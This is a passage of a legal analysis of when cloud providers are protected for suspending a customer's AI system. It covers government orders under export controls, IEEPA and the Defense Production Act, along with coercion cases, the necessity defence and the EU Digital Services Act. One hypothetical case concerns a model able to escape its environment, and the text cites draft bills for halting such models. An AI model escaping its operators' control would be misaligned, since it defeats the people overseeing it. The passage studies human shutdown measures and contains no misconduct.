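The copyright procedure would be hard to transfer to dangerous AI because it restores the material unless the accuser sues. The laboratory that issued the warning in Case 3, unlike a copyright owner, probably has no claim against the customer, so the provider would have to switch the model back on after 14 business days however strong the warning was. The telephone rule would work better because it ties the end of the block to what the carrier knows. In Case 3, it would let the provider keep the model paused while the warning was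 credible and require the provider to restore service as soon as it knew that the laboratory's test was faulty. The requirement of competitive neutrality would also address the danger, exposed by *Enigma*, that a provider could use safety as a pretext to shut down a rival.

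## Suspending at a government's request or order

A government official may phone a provider and ask it to suspend a customer's AI system, or an agency may send an order that the provider must obey. The customer goes offline either way, but the provider has different legal defences in each case.

A provider that suspends a system on its own initiative or at a government's request relies on its contract and on laws such as Section 230 for protection. A provider under a binding order may lose Section 230's protection, but the statute authorizing the order often grants its own immunity. A provider is in the worst position when an official has issued no order but has made it afraid to refuse.

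### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

According to the government's account, as related by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, officials asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to fix a weakness in the safeguards of its Fable 5 model or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

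A cloud firm may have prompted the order. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government's source was Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. S&P Global reports that the head of export controls would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". A provider that is unsure of its legal position can give its evidence to an agency and let the agency decide whether to issue an order.

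However, this order had a weak legal basis for stopping a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it, a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This suggests many members thought Commerce lacked the power. One Anthropic customer has sued the United States to have the letter set aside.

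Export control law also does not appear to expressly protect a company that obeys such a letter from lawsuits by its customers. A provider would have to rely on its contract or on the general rule that a government order can excuse a breach of contract. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, applies that rule even to an invalid order if the company acted in good faith. But an American customer could object that an order about foreigners did not require the provider to cut off Americans. The provider would then have to show that it could not separate the two groups in time.

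### What "voluntarily" excludes

Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects action "voluntarily taken in good faith". The statute does not define "voluntarily", but in ordinary English, someone who obeys an order to avoid a penalty does not act voluntarily. Congress wanted to encourage services to police themselves, and it had no need to encourage them to obey orders.

A provider under an order could argue that it would have suspended the model anyway. Notes from before the order would support this, particularly if they show that staff had already decided to pause the machines. Without such notes, the argument looks like an afterthought. Subsection (c)(1) does not contain the word "voluntarily", so a provider under an order can still invoke it for a public chatbot, within the limits set by the *Barnes* line of cases.

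A noncoercive request should not make a suspension involuntary, since following advice is a voluntary act. But it can make it harder to meet another condition of (c)(2)(A), that the *provider* considers the material objectionable. If the only recorded reason is "Commerce asked us to", the customer will argue that the provider never formed a view. The provider should therefore assess the official's information itself, even if only for ten minutes, and record its conclusion.

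### Orders under the emergency economic powers law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most US sanctions, lets the President restrict transactions and freeze property to deal with a foreign threat, after declaring a national emergency. Section 1702(a)(3) bars courts from holding a person liable for "anything done or omitted in good faith" in connection with administering the Act, or in reliance on it or on a "regulation, instruction, or direction" issued under it.

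The Ninth Circuit interpreted this protection broadly in April 2026, in a case involving a bank's mistake. Bank of America periodically asked customers who were Iranian citizens to prove that they did not live in Iran. In letters to one of them, Mohammad Nia, the bank wrongly listed an immigration form as permanent proof of residence. Nia submitted the form, but the bank later rejected it and, in October 2019, closed his account. He sued under discrimination and consumer protection laws.

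In *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.*, Judge VanDyke (2026) rejected Nia's argument that the immunity covers only what the sanctions rules compel. The words "pursuant to", "reliance", "instruction" and "direction" do not imply compulsion. It was enough that the bank had built its policy around the sanctions rules and followed official guidance. VanDyke found no evidence of bad faith in the mix-up over the form, or in a handful of complaints about a bank with 67,000 Iranian account holders since 2016.

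A cloud provider could make the same argument if, while carrying out a sanctions order, it froze the wrong account or shut off more than the order required because it could not isolate the target. But the bank could point to specific rules, so *Nia* does not help a provider that merely shares the government's general worries about AI.

IEEPA also offers a defense to the contract claim. Under the statute, compliance with a direction is "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes of the obligation" of whoever complies. The provider would argue that this covers its promise to supply processors. The customer might reply that the provision concerns debts and property that a person hands over to the government, since a predecessor of IEEPA dealt with enemy assets in wartime. The provider could then rely on the broader immunity for good-faith acts.

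IEEPA could support an order to suspend an AI workload only if the threat is foreign and a foreign party has an interest in the property or transaction. An emergency over cyberattacks is in force until April 1, 2027 (PRIA, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). It targets malicious activity that comes wholly or substantially from abroad (White House, 2025). It would cover Case 1, the attacking agent, if the customer were foreign. Case 2, the weapons adviser, would need a different emergency, such as the long-standing one over weapons of mass destruction. In Case 3, the precaution, IEEPA would not cover an American customer with no foreign owners or partners.

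A provider that receives an IEEPA order should check the order for the emergency and executive order behind it, the foreign person whose interest brings the account within the Act, the accounts or machines affected, and what the provider must do to them. A customer that publishes its model weights might invoke the exception for "informational materials", which the Harvard Law Review links to free access to information. IEEPA does not expressly protect compliance with an order that a court later strikes down, so the provider would have to argue that its good-faith reliance was enough.

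### The unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud firms under IEEPA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" that prohibit or limit accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers in a country where such use is common.

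Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, though its summary relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training, but the special measures rest on a 2021 order.

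Even a final rule would be too slow for most emergencies, because Commerce would have to investigate and make a finding before imposing a special measure. The rule would be more useful against a customer that keeps returning under new names. A provider that closed an account to comply could claim the IEEPA immunity, and under *Nia* it might keep that immunity even if its identity checks flagged the wrong customer.

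### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives stronger immunity and does not require a foreign threat. Under § 4557 of the U.S. Code, no person is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the DPA, even if a court later declares it invalid. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 CFR 700.90* (1984) repeats this protection for the Commerce Department's own orders.

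Section 4557 does not mention good faith and makes no exception for contract claims, so it should defeat the customer's demand for the full $5.55 million. But it does not make the government pay the provider's costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the clause gave the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a wartime herbicide, no right to reimbursement for settling lawsuits.

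It is harder to say whether the DPA can support an order to *stop* computing. Its main purpose is to obtain supplies. The President can require companies to put defence contracts first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. But Commerce's regulations allow an allocation "directive" to prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. An order barring the provider from running one workload on 1,024 processors would fit that wording. A court might still object that the government was using a supply law to regulate AI safety.

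Under the regulations, an allocation order must describe the required action, give start and end dates, carry an authorised signature, and state that it is certified for national defence use. A provider should check for all of these and confirm that the allocation power was in force at the time, because Congress renews it for limited periods. The immunity in § 4557 does not expire when the power does.

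The DPA also provides for *voluntary agreements*, under which companies plan joint action with the government's approval. Section 4558 gives participants a defence to antitrust claims. They also have a defence to a contract claim if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency, though they must still limit the customer's losses as much as they can. Cloud firms could use such an agreement to settle in advance how they would suspend an agent that moves between them. CISA 2015 does little to protect this kind of coordination. The agreement takes time to negotiate and approve, so firms would have to start well before the emergency.

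### Handing over the customer's data

Officials who ask for a suspension will often ask for evidence too. The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 privacy law that Section 230 does not affect, generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications. However, Section 2702(b)(8) of the Act allows disclosure to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires it without delay.

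Case 2 fits this exception well. A provider that honestly believed a model was helping someone build a biological weapon could give the FBI the relevant conversations, even if specialists later found them harmless. Case 3 is more doubtful, because the provider would need to connect an escape to a risk of death or physical injury. Fear that the model would steal computing time would not be enough.

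Under section 2707(e), good-faith reliance on a court order, a warrant or a statutory authorisation is a complete defence to any civil or criminal action "under this chapter or any other law". The phrase "any other law" could cover a contract claim over the disclosure of data. The defence does not cover suspension, however, because the chapter authorises accessing, disclosing and preserving data, but not shutting down a customer's machines.

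Section 2707(e) therefore could not cover the nine days offline, however a warrant or disclosure request was worded. The closest provision in the Act is § 2703(f), which lets a government body require a provider to preserve records while the government seeks a court order. A provider might briefly pause a machine to copy its disk for that purpose, but could hardly justify keeping the machine off for another eight days.

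### When a request becomes coercion

In an emergency, an informal request is more likely than any of these orders, because a phone call takes minutes. In 2024, the Supreme Court decided two First Amendment cases about officials pressuring private companies.

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this stated a First Amendment claim. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not coerce it in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. Conduct is coercive if a reasonable person would understand it, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived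 a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

*Murthy v. Missouri* concerned federal officials who had pressed social networks to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two states and five users asked for an order barring further pressure. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the order they sought. The platforms had moderated similar posts before the officials intervened and had often used their own judgement, so the users could not show that the government was likely to cause the next removal of their posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

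These cases help a suspended customer sue the official more than they help the provider defend itself. The First Amendment restrains governments, and a company that gives in to government pressure is not normally treated as part of the government. *Vullo* also does not excuse a company that breaks a contract under that pressure. A customer suing the official would have to show that the official was targeting speech, which is easier if the official objected to a chatbot's political answers than if the official objected to a model's ability to copy itself.

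Notes that show the provider used its own judgement help to prove that it acted voluntarily, which supports immunity under Section 230(c)(2)(A). Under *Murthy*, the same notes make it harder for the customer to blame the official, which leaves the provider as the obvious defendant. The provider should keep the notes anyway, because it gains no immunity by acting under a government threat and may lose its immunity under (c)(2)(A).

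### Case 3 with a phone call

Suppose a Commerce Department official calls the provider at 8 p.m. She says government scientists find the laboratory's warning credible and asks the provider to pause the customer's model. She names no statute, and when asked what happens if the provider refuses, she says the decision is up to the provider. The provider checks the laboratory's report and pauses the machines that night.

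This suspension is voluntary. The government's call is good evidence that the provider acted honestly, and it helps show that the provider's judgement was reasonable. Reasonableness matters under AWS's suspension clause, but it does little where Google's or Microsoft's terms require an actual violation. The call does not make Section 230 fit Case 3 any better.

The compliance immunities do not apply when an official calls a provider about an AI model but gives no direction under IEEPA or order under the DPA. One precedent for treating informal pressure more generously is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), in which the Fifth Circuit accepted that informal government requests to put military work first during the Vietnam War could excuse late deliveries of airliners. But those requests were part of an established defence procurement policy, and the sales contract excused delays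 caused by government action. A single call about an AI model is not part of such a policy, though the provider's contract might contain a similar clause.

Suppose the official adds that Commerce will remember the answer when the provider next applies for an export licence. She has power over the provider and has mentioned a consequence, so a court could well find a threat under *Vullo*. The customer would argue that the provider no longer acted "voluntarily", and the provider still has no order to show a judge. It should ask her to put the demand in writing and name her legal authority. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a reply, the provider should decide on the evidence it has and, if it pauses the model, record why it would have done so without the threat.

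### Case 3 with a written order

Suppose the official instead sends a signed DPA directive, and the provider complies. The directive identifies the 1,024 processors, prohibits the provider from running the customer's model on them for six days, and includes the required certification.

The customer's claim for damages over those six days should fail under § 4557, whether it is for breach of contract, interference or damage to property, and so should a claim by a hospital that relied on the model. The provider keeps its immunity even if a judge later decides that Commerce exceeded its authority under the DPA, so the government bears the risk of a doubtful legal theory. A forged directive would not give the provider immunity, because nobody issued it under the DPA. The provider should therefore call the department back on a published number before it acts.

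Section 4557 bars damages and penalties but does not mention injunctions, so the customer could ask a court to order the service restored. But a judge is unlikely to make the provider disobey a federal directive that is still in force, so the customer would do better to challenge the directive itself.

The provider can still be liable for anything it does beyond the order. If it keeps the machines off for all nine days, the last three days cost the customer $184,320 in processor time alone, and the provider would have to argue that the delay resulted "indirectly" from compliance. That argument may succeed if restarting the cluster safely took three days, but not if nobody noticed that the order had ended. Locking the customer's whole account raises the same problem, since the order named only the processors.

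### AI laws and bills up to December 2026

No federal or state AI law enacted by December 2026 appears to protect a host that suspends a customer's model. Federal proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous systems had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those duties fall on developers, and although they may give a provider better evidence for a suspension, they do not excuse a mistaken suspension.

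More legislation is likely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules that include mandatory kill switches, though divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California published recommendations on November 18 that include ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies.

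Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to the three test cases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government halt a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for one.

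A judge's order would give a host a much stronger legal basis for suspending a system than a phone call from an official, but only if the order also covered the host. If it were addressed only to the developer, the host would have to work out whether it had to switch off its machines and whether its contract allowed it to. Congress could settle both questions by naming hosts in the statute that authorizes such orders and adding an immunity like the one in § 4557. Australian law similarly protects some companies that follow government directions.

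## Necessity as a defence in an emergency

A provider that suspends an AI system without a government order or the protection of any statute can still raise the common-law defence of *necessity*. Under this privilege, courts have long allowed people to damage someone else's property to prevent a greater harm. The defence does not depend on Section 230's list of objectionable material or on CISA 2015's definition of a threat, and CISA 2015 expressly preserves common-law defences.

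*Public necessity* applies when a disaster threatens a whole community, and a person who acts under it usually owes the property owner nothing. *Private necessity* applies when serious harm threatens particular people or their property, and the person who acts usually has to pay for the damage.

### Public necessity: the house in San Francisco

On December 24, 1849, John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, had a house and store blown up with gunpowder to stop a fire that was spreading through the city. Pascal Surocco and the other owners were still carrying out their goods at the time. They claimed $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial. Geary appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

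The court held that someone who destroys a house "in good faith, and under apparent necessity" to stop a fire is not personally liable to the owner. Otherwise, one stubborn owner could let a whole city burn. The owners could not recover for their goods either, because waiting for people to empty a building would often make it useless to demolish it. The court wrote about any person who destroys a house, not only officials, so a private company could invoke the rule.

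The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, excuses an act that a person reasonably believes necessary to avert a public disaster. Section 196 covers entry onto land, and § 262 covers movable property. In *Hager v. Tire Recyclers, Inc* (1995), the Court of Appeals of Oregon quoted the Restatement's examples of such a disaster: fire, flood, earthquake and pestilence.

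A provider would need the defence in § 262 only if a customer's weights and data count as property that someone can wrongfully take. They might in at least one state, New York, whose highest court let an insurance agent sue a company that had taken back a leased computer and kept his electronic files (*Thyroff v. Nationwide*, 2007).

Some would compensate the owner for the loss. In *Emergency Takings*, Lee (2015) points out that the US government must pay for property it seizes and uses in an emergency, but not for property it destroys, although the owner loses the same amount either way. Lee would have the government pay at least part of the loss, and would accept less than full payment only when the emergency severely limits its ability to pay. A large cloud firm could seldom claim that an emergency had limited its ability to pay so severely. According to Sussmann in the *Ottawa Law Review*,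 a court in Quebec, whose private law is not based on English common law, made the city pay in 1901 for a house it had demolished to stop a fire.

### Private necessity: the ship in Duluth

On November 27, 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, as the wind reached 50 miles an hour. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that frayed or snapped. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night, and a jury later awarded the dock's owners $500 for the damage.

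The Supreme Court of Minnesota's *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910) upheld the award of damages for the dock even though the crew had shown good seamanship. The ship's owner had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it tied to the dock, which damaged the dock. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had hit another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. Judge Lewis dissented because he thought a careful crew caught in a storm was not at fault.

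Section 197 of the Restatement states the rule for land, and § 263 states it for movable property. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2005. Affirmative Defense* (2024), a standard jury instruction, reprints § 197. That section allows a person to enter another's land if this reasonably appears necessary to prevent serious harm to anyone or their property. A person who enters for their own benefit or a third party's must pay for the harm they do, unless the landowner's wrongful or careless conduct caused the danger.

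Private necessity therefore makes the act lawful but does not give immunity from paying for the damage it causes. This still helps a provider somewhat, because a customer would find it harder to claim punitive damages for a lawful act. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity*, a set of teaching notes, adds that an owner may not use force to resist someone exercising the privilege.

A provider protecting its own hardware might do better under a related privilege in § 260(1). In *Tubbs v. Delk* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1996), a mall owner took a man's camera during a dispute outside a locked shop, to draw him away from customers and into the office. The owner returned it undamaged in less than five minutes. The court excused him because he reasonably believed he needed to protect the mall, and because the harm he did was not unreasonable compared with the harm he feared. The rule the court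 quoted does not mention a duty to pay. But a nine-day suspension is a much larger intrusion.

### What the provider has to prove

The provider needs to show that there was an apparent and imminent danger, that it reasonably believed it had to act, and that its action was proportionate to the danger. California's jury instruction puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

The provider was wrong about the danger in all three test cases, so it needs a court to accept that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough. The Restatement and the California instruction both accept this, but an older New Jersey decision, *American Print Works v Lawrence*, was harsher. The case arose from the New York fire of 1835, and the court held that a citizen who destroys buildings to stop a fire acts "at the peril of being held responsible for an error of judgment".

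Both a provider and a suspended customer could quote *Surocco*. The Supreme Court of California accepted "apparent" necessity, but also wrote that the necessity "must be clearly shown". Geary could easily show it because the fire reached the site within minutes and would have destroyed the house anyway. A suspended customer, by contrast, would have lost nothing if the provider had not acted.

A person can also be right about the danger but wrong about the remedy. In *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), an English court excused a gamekeeper who burned strips of heather on somebody else's land to stop a fire, although other people put the fire out before it got there. The fire was real, whereas a provider that suspends a harmless system is wrong about the danger itself. A court could treat that more basic mistake less generously.

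### The three cases

The danger is most imminent in Case 1, the attacking agent, because the attack appears to be under way. Complaints from staff at several companies make the provider's belief in the danger reasonable. But a break-in at a few companies is not a public disaster unless they run something like a power grid, so the provider could probably claim only private necessity and would have to pay for any damage to the customer's property.

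The provider might escape that duty by arguing that the customer was careless not to tell its host about a planned test attack. That argument requires a court to apply the exception in § 197 to data as well as land. Under § 197, the privilege also does not cover someone who has reason to know that the people they are protecting do not want the help. The companies had agreed to the attack, but the provider had no reason to know this because their own staff were complaining.

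The apparent danger in Case 2, the weapons adviser, is closest to the Restatement's idea of a public disaster, which includes pestilence of the kind a biological weapon could cause. Imminence is harder to show, because a person who has read instructions still has to obtain materials and make the weapon. Transcripts in which a user describes a finished culture and a date would justify an immediate pause, but if they contained only general questions, the provider would have time to call a specialist, who might clear the model the same day.

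In Case 3, the precaution, the provider has only a prediction, so imminence and scale are both hard to prove. A warning about a specific weakness in the customer's environment would help here too, because a court might compare the pause to pulling down a house in the path of a fire. If the model is merely capable of escaping from somewhere, the emergency has not begun. The provider should also check whether it caused the weakness, because the legal scholar Virgo, according to the UBC Wiki, would deny private necessity to anyone whose own negligence created the danger.

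### Changing the odds, the time and the alternatives

In Case 3, suppose an escape would cause $1 billion in damage and a pause would certainly prevent it. The pause costs the customer $5.55 million, so it prevents more expected harm than it causes if the chance of an escape is above about 0.56%, or 1 in 180. A court would probably want a much higher probability before calling a disaster "imminent".

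Suppose the provider could instead block the model's traffic, which would cost the customer $1 million and remove nine-tenths of the risk. Pausing the machines would cost $4.55 million more and remove only the remaining tenth. The chance of an escape would have to be above about 4.6%, or 1 in 22, to justify that extra cost. A warning may therefore easily justify some action without justifying a pause.

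Karnow (2003) raised this difficulty in *Strike and Counterstrike* when he considered whether the victim of a computer attack could plead self-defence for disabling the attacker's machine. He asked why the victim's software, if it can identify the attack and pinpoint the machine, could not simply block the attack. He also warned that almost any security failure looks easy to prevent in hindsight. A cloud provider would find his question even harder to answer because it controls the customer's network connection. Its best answer is that a block would not have worked, perhaps because the agent kept finding new routes out or the danger was to the machines themselves.

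If a provider has only minutes to act, a jury should forgive it for choosing a crude measure. But once the machines are paused, the provider has time to inspect its logs, question the laboratory and try a narrower restriction, so the suspension is much easier to defend in its first hour than on its eighth day.

A New York case shows how a court can treat an emergency step separately from what follows. In 1981 a transformer fire left a leased car in the basement of a state office building contaminated with toxic chemicals. The State seized the car, tried to clean it, then gave up and disposed of it. In *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State* (1992), the State could give no detail of the cleaning except that someone had once used a common household cleaner. New York's Appellate Division accepted that the seizure was privileged but made the State pay for the car.

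The court held that someone who has already seized a dangerous object, and reasonably believes a milder measure might make it safe, must show a reasonable effort at that measure before destroying the object. It did not require this of everyone. A provider that pauses a model and later deletes it would have to meet the same requirement, and would struggle to do so.

### Why necessity does not answer the contract claim

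Necessity is a defence to trespass and conversion, which are wrongs against property. A cloud provider owns its processors, so it does not need this defence to switch them off. But necessity does not by itself release the provider from its contractual promise to keep them running, and that is the release it needs.

The defence is more useful against someone who owns property on the provider's machines but has no contract with the provider. If the customer was running another company's model, that company might sue the provider for locking away its weights, and public necessity would be a complete defence. The hospital that relied on the model is in a different position because the suspension did not touch anything it owned.

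Two doctrines of contract law might excuse the broken promise. One is *impracticability*, which applies when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable, through no fault of the party that has to perform. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, performance can be impracticable because it would put people or property at disproportionate risk. A reasonable fear can be enough, as in *The Kronprinzessin Cecilie* (1917), where the US Supreme Court excused the owner of a German liner that turned back to America with a cargo of gold in July 1914, days before Britain and Germany went to war.

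But the war happened, while the danger in the test cases turned out not to exist, so the provider would have to argue that the credible warning was itself the unexpected event. The customer would reply that cloud contracts list the grounds for suspension, so the parties had already considered dangerous use and decided who bore the risk. Even if the provider won, it would probably have to refund the $552,960 in processor fees, because a party excused from performing cannot normally keep payment for what it did not deliver.

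A court can also refuse to enforce a promise when *public policy* clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. That could well apply to a clause that forbade suspension even while a model was helping someone build a weapon, but probably not to an ordinary promise to supply processors, particularly if the customer was using them lawfully. The public policy argument is stronger against an order to restore service, because judges already weigh the public interest when deciding whether to grant one, as Judge Rothstein did in Parler's case.

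### An old doctrine in a software emergency

No court appears to have applied necessity to the shutdown of a computer system. In 2003, Karnow found no directly relevant case on self-defence by computer and thought nuisance law, which lets people remove certain harms themselves, was more promising. An undated USENIX article also found no clear answer on whether administrators may disable remote machines that attack them. Both sources concern interference with someone else's computer, whereas a provider may be pausing its own machines.

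Courts have already adapted property torts to computers. *Trespass Torts and Self-Help for an Electronic Age* (Sharkey, 2008) describes how trespass to movable property, a nearly forgotten claim, was revived against spam, hacking and spyware. If a customer can bring this claim against a provider, the provider should be able to raise the long-standing defence of necessity.

The doctrine's age is a weak objection in itself. Graziano (2023), in *The Stewardship Model of Necessity*, traces it to a medieval belief that owners had to use their property for the good of the community, and that the poor could take what a landowner wrongly failed to give them. This belief explains why an emergency can override ownership, but it gives less reason for an emergency to override a promise.

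The lack of such a defence can also cause harm. Sussmann recounts that in 1788, Pennsylvania's chief justice blamed the spread of the Great Fire of London on a Lord Mayor who would not pull down wooden houses because he feared a lawsuit. The same fear could make a provider's on-call engineer hesitate to suspend a suspected dangerous AI system.

Necessity would do little to reassure that engineer, because reasonableness usually depends on disputed facts and a jury may decide it years later. A legislature could remove much of this uncertainty. In *American Print Works v Lawrence*, the judge explained that a statute had let named officers decide whether a building had to come down, and had made their judgement conclusive. However, Lee notes that the New York statute in force during the 1835 fire compensated the owners of demolished buildings but not the owners of goods stored inside, and a long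 series of lawsuits followed. A modern law that covered rented machines but left out the data on them would risk the same dispute.

Proving the danger may be a provider's greatest difficulty. Geary could prove that the fire had burned past where the house had stood. But if a provider pauses a dangerous model in time, no harm occurs, and a jury will see much the same evidence as if the model had been harmless.

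## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom gives a cloud provider general immunity for suspending a customer by mistake. EU law protects a provider from some claims over what its customers do, but requires it to act fairly and give reasons when it suspends one. A provider facing a claim from a suspended customer must rely mostly on its contract with that customer.

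The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates firms that carry or store other people's information, including firms based outside the EU that offer services there. Lawyers often compare its Article 7 with Section 230(c)(2) because both protect firms that act voluntarily and in good faith.

### What Article 7 protects

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a host from liability for information its customers store if the host does not know of anything illegal, or acts quickly once it does. A host can lose this exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. A cautious host might therefore avoid inspecting its customers' systems. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when a New York court treated it as a publisher of its users' posts because it edited its bulletin boards.

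Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it diligently and in good faith investigates illegal content or tries to remove or disable access to it.

The exemption that Article 7 preserves covers only claims about the customer's content. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, limit the liability rules to claims "in relation to illegal content provided by the recipients of the service". If the agent in Case 1 had really been attacking other companies, those companies might have sued the provider, and Article 7 would have helped the provider. But the customer is suing over the provider's own decision to switch off its machines, and Article 7 has no equivalent of the words in Section 230(c)(2) that bar liability for the restriction itself.

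The EU standard of conduct is also stricter than the American one. According to recital 26, good faith and diligence include acting in an objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate way, with safeguards against removing lawful content. A host that uses automated tools should take reasonable steps to keep the tools' error rate as low as possible. A provider that sincerely believed an anonymous tip but never checked it might meet the American standard but not the EU one.

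Even with Article 7, a host that acquires "actual knowledge" through its own investigation keeps the exemption only if it then acts quickly. A host that finds convincing evidence of an attack therefore has a strong reason to suspend the customer, but it has no immunity if the evidence turns out to be misleading.

### Is an AI system "illegal content"?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a customer. Its recitals list cloud computing as an example. Model weights and code that a customer uploads easily fit this definition.

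A running model is harder to classify as hosting, because the definition mentions storage but not computation. Recital 13 refers to "storage and computing services", which suggests that the legislators did not mean to separate them. But the classification depends on what each service technically does, and the DSA applies only to the services that qualify. A court could treat the customer's storage account as hosting and the rented processors as something else.

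It is also unclear who provides a chatbot's answers, since the model generates them only when a user asks. The customer arguably does, because it chose the model and runs the service. But if the cloud firm built the model, a claimant could argue that the firm provided the answers itself and has no exemption for them.

Information is *illegal content* if it breaks EU law or a member state's law, either "in itself or in relation to an activity". Unlike Section 230's list of objectionable material, this definition doesn't depend on what the provider thinks.

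- In Case 1, the agent's commands would have been illegal content if they had been part of an unauthorised break-in. The companies had agreed to the test, so they were not.
- In Case 2, detailed help towards a biological weapon could break national laws on weapons or terrorism. The harmless answers that the model actually gave would not.
- In Case 3, no obvious law forbids a model to have the *ability* to escape, so the weights would not be illegal content even if the laboratory had been right.

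The provider should keep its exemption despite the mistakes in Cases 1 and 2, because Article 7 covers measures "aimed at" illegal content. But the exemption does little for a mistaken provider, since nobody was harmed by an attack or weapon for which it might have been liable. In Case 3 the provider was not aiming at illegal content, so Article 7 probably does not apply.

### What the customer can demand

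The DSA places some duties on all intermediaries, others on all hosts, and others only on *online platforms*, which are hosts that distribute customers' information to the public.

| Provision | Who must comply | What a suspended customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | All intermediaries | Published rules, and fair enforcement of them |
| Article 17 | All hosts | Specific reasons, by the day the restriction starts |
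| Articles 20 and 21 | Online platforms, except most small ones | A free internal complaint, and access to an outside dispute body |
| Article 23 | Online platforms, except most small ones | A warning before suspension for frequent, manifestly illegal content |
| Article 54 | All intermediaries | A right to seek compensation for breaches of the DSA |

A cloud firm that only supplies the infrastructure for someone else's website or application is not an online platform. The customers in the test cases are therefore entitled to reasons for the suspension but not to an internal appeal, although they can always go to court.

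Article 14 is the provision that most affects how much a provider can suspend. A provider must apply its terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the customer's interests. If blocking a few network addresses would have stopped the agent, a customer could argue that pausing 1,024 processors was disproportionate even if the contract allowed it. Under the recitals, a host responding to a complaint should take "strictly targeted" action against the specific illegal items. This is practical for a website with one unlawful page, but when an agent is spread across a cluster, the provider may not be able to isolate the offending part in time, and it should record why.

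Article 17 expressly covers suspending a service "in whole or in part" and suspending an account. The provider must tell the customer what it has restricted and, where relevant, for how long, what facts and legal or contractual ground it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. This duty doesn't apply when the provider is obeying an official order against illegal content. Article 9 has separate notice rules for those orders.

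It also applies only if the provider acted because the customer's information was illegal or incompatible with its terms. In Case 3 the provider might argue that it was securing its network and had no complaint about the customer's information. That argument would save it only the effort of sending an email, and a judge would dislike it. The provider should send the reasons anyway, particularly under a contract like AWS's, where the right to suspend depends on giving notice.

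Article 54 of the DSA lets customers seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the Act. The Irish government confirmed in a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2023) that this right depends on an infringement of the Act's obligations. A mistaken suspension is not automatically an infringement. Reed Smith's *Compensation claims under the Digital Services Act* adds that the customer must prove that the infringement caused the loss and quantify the loss.

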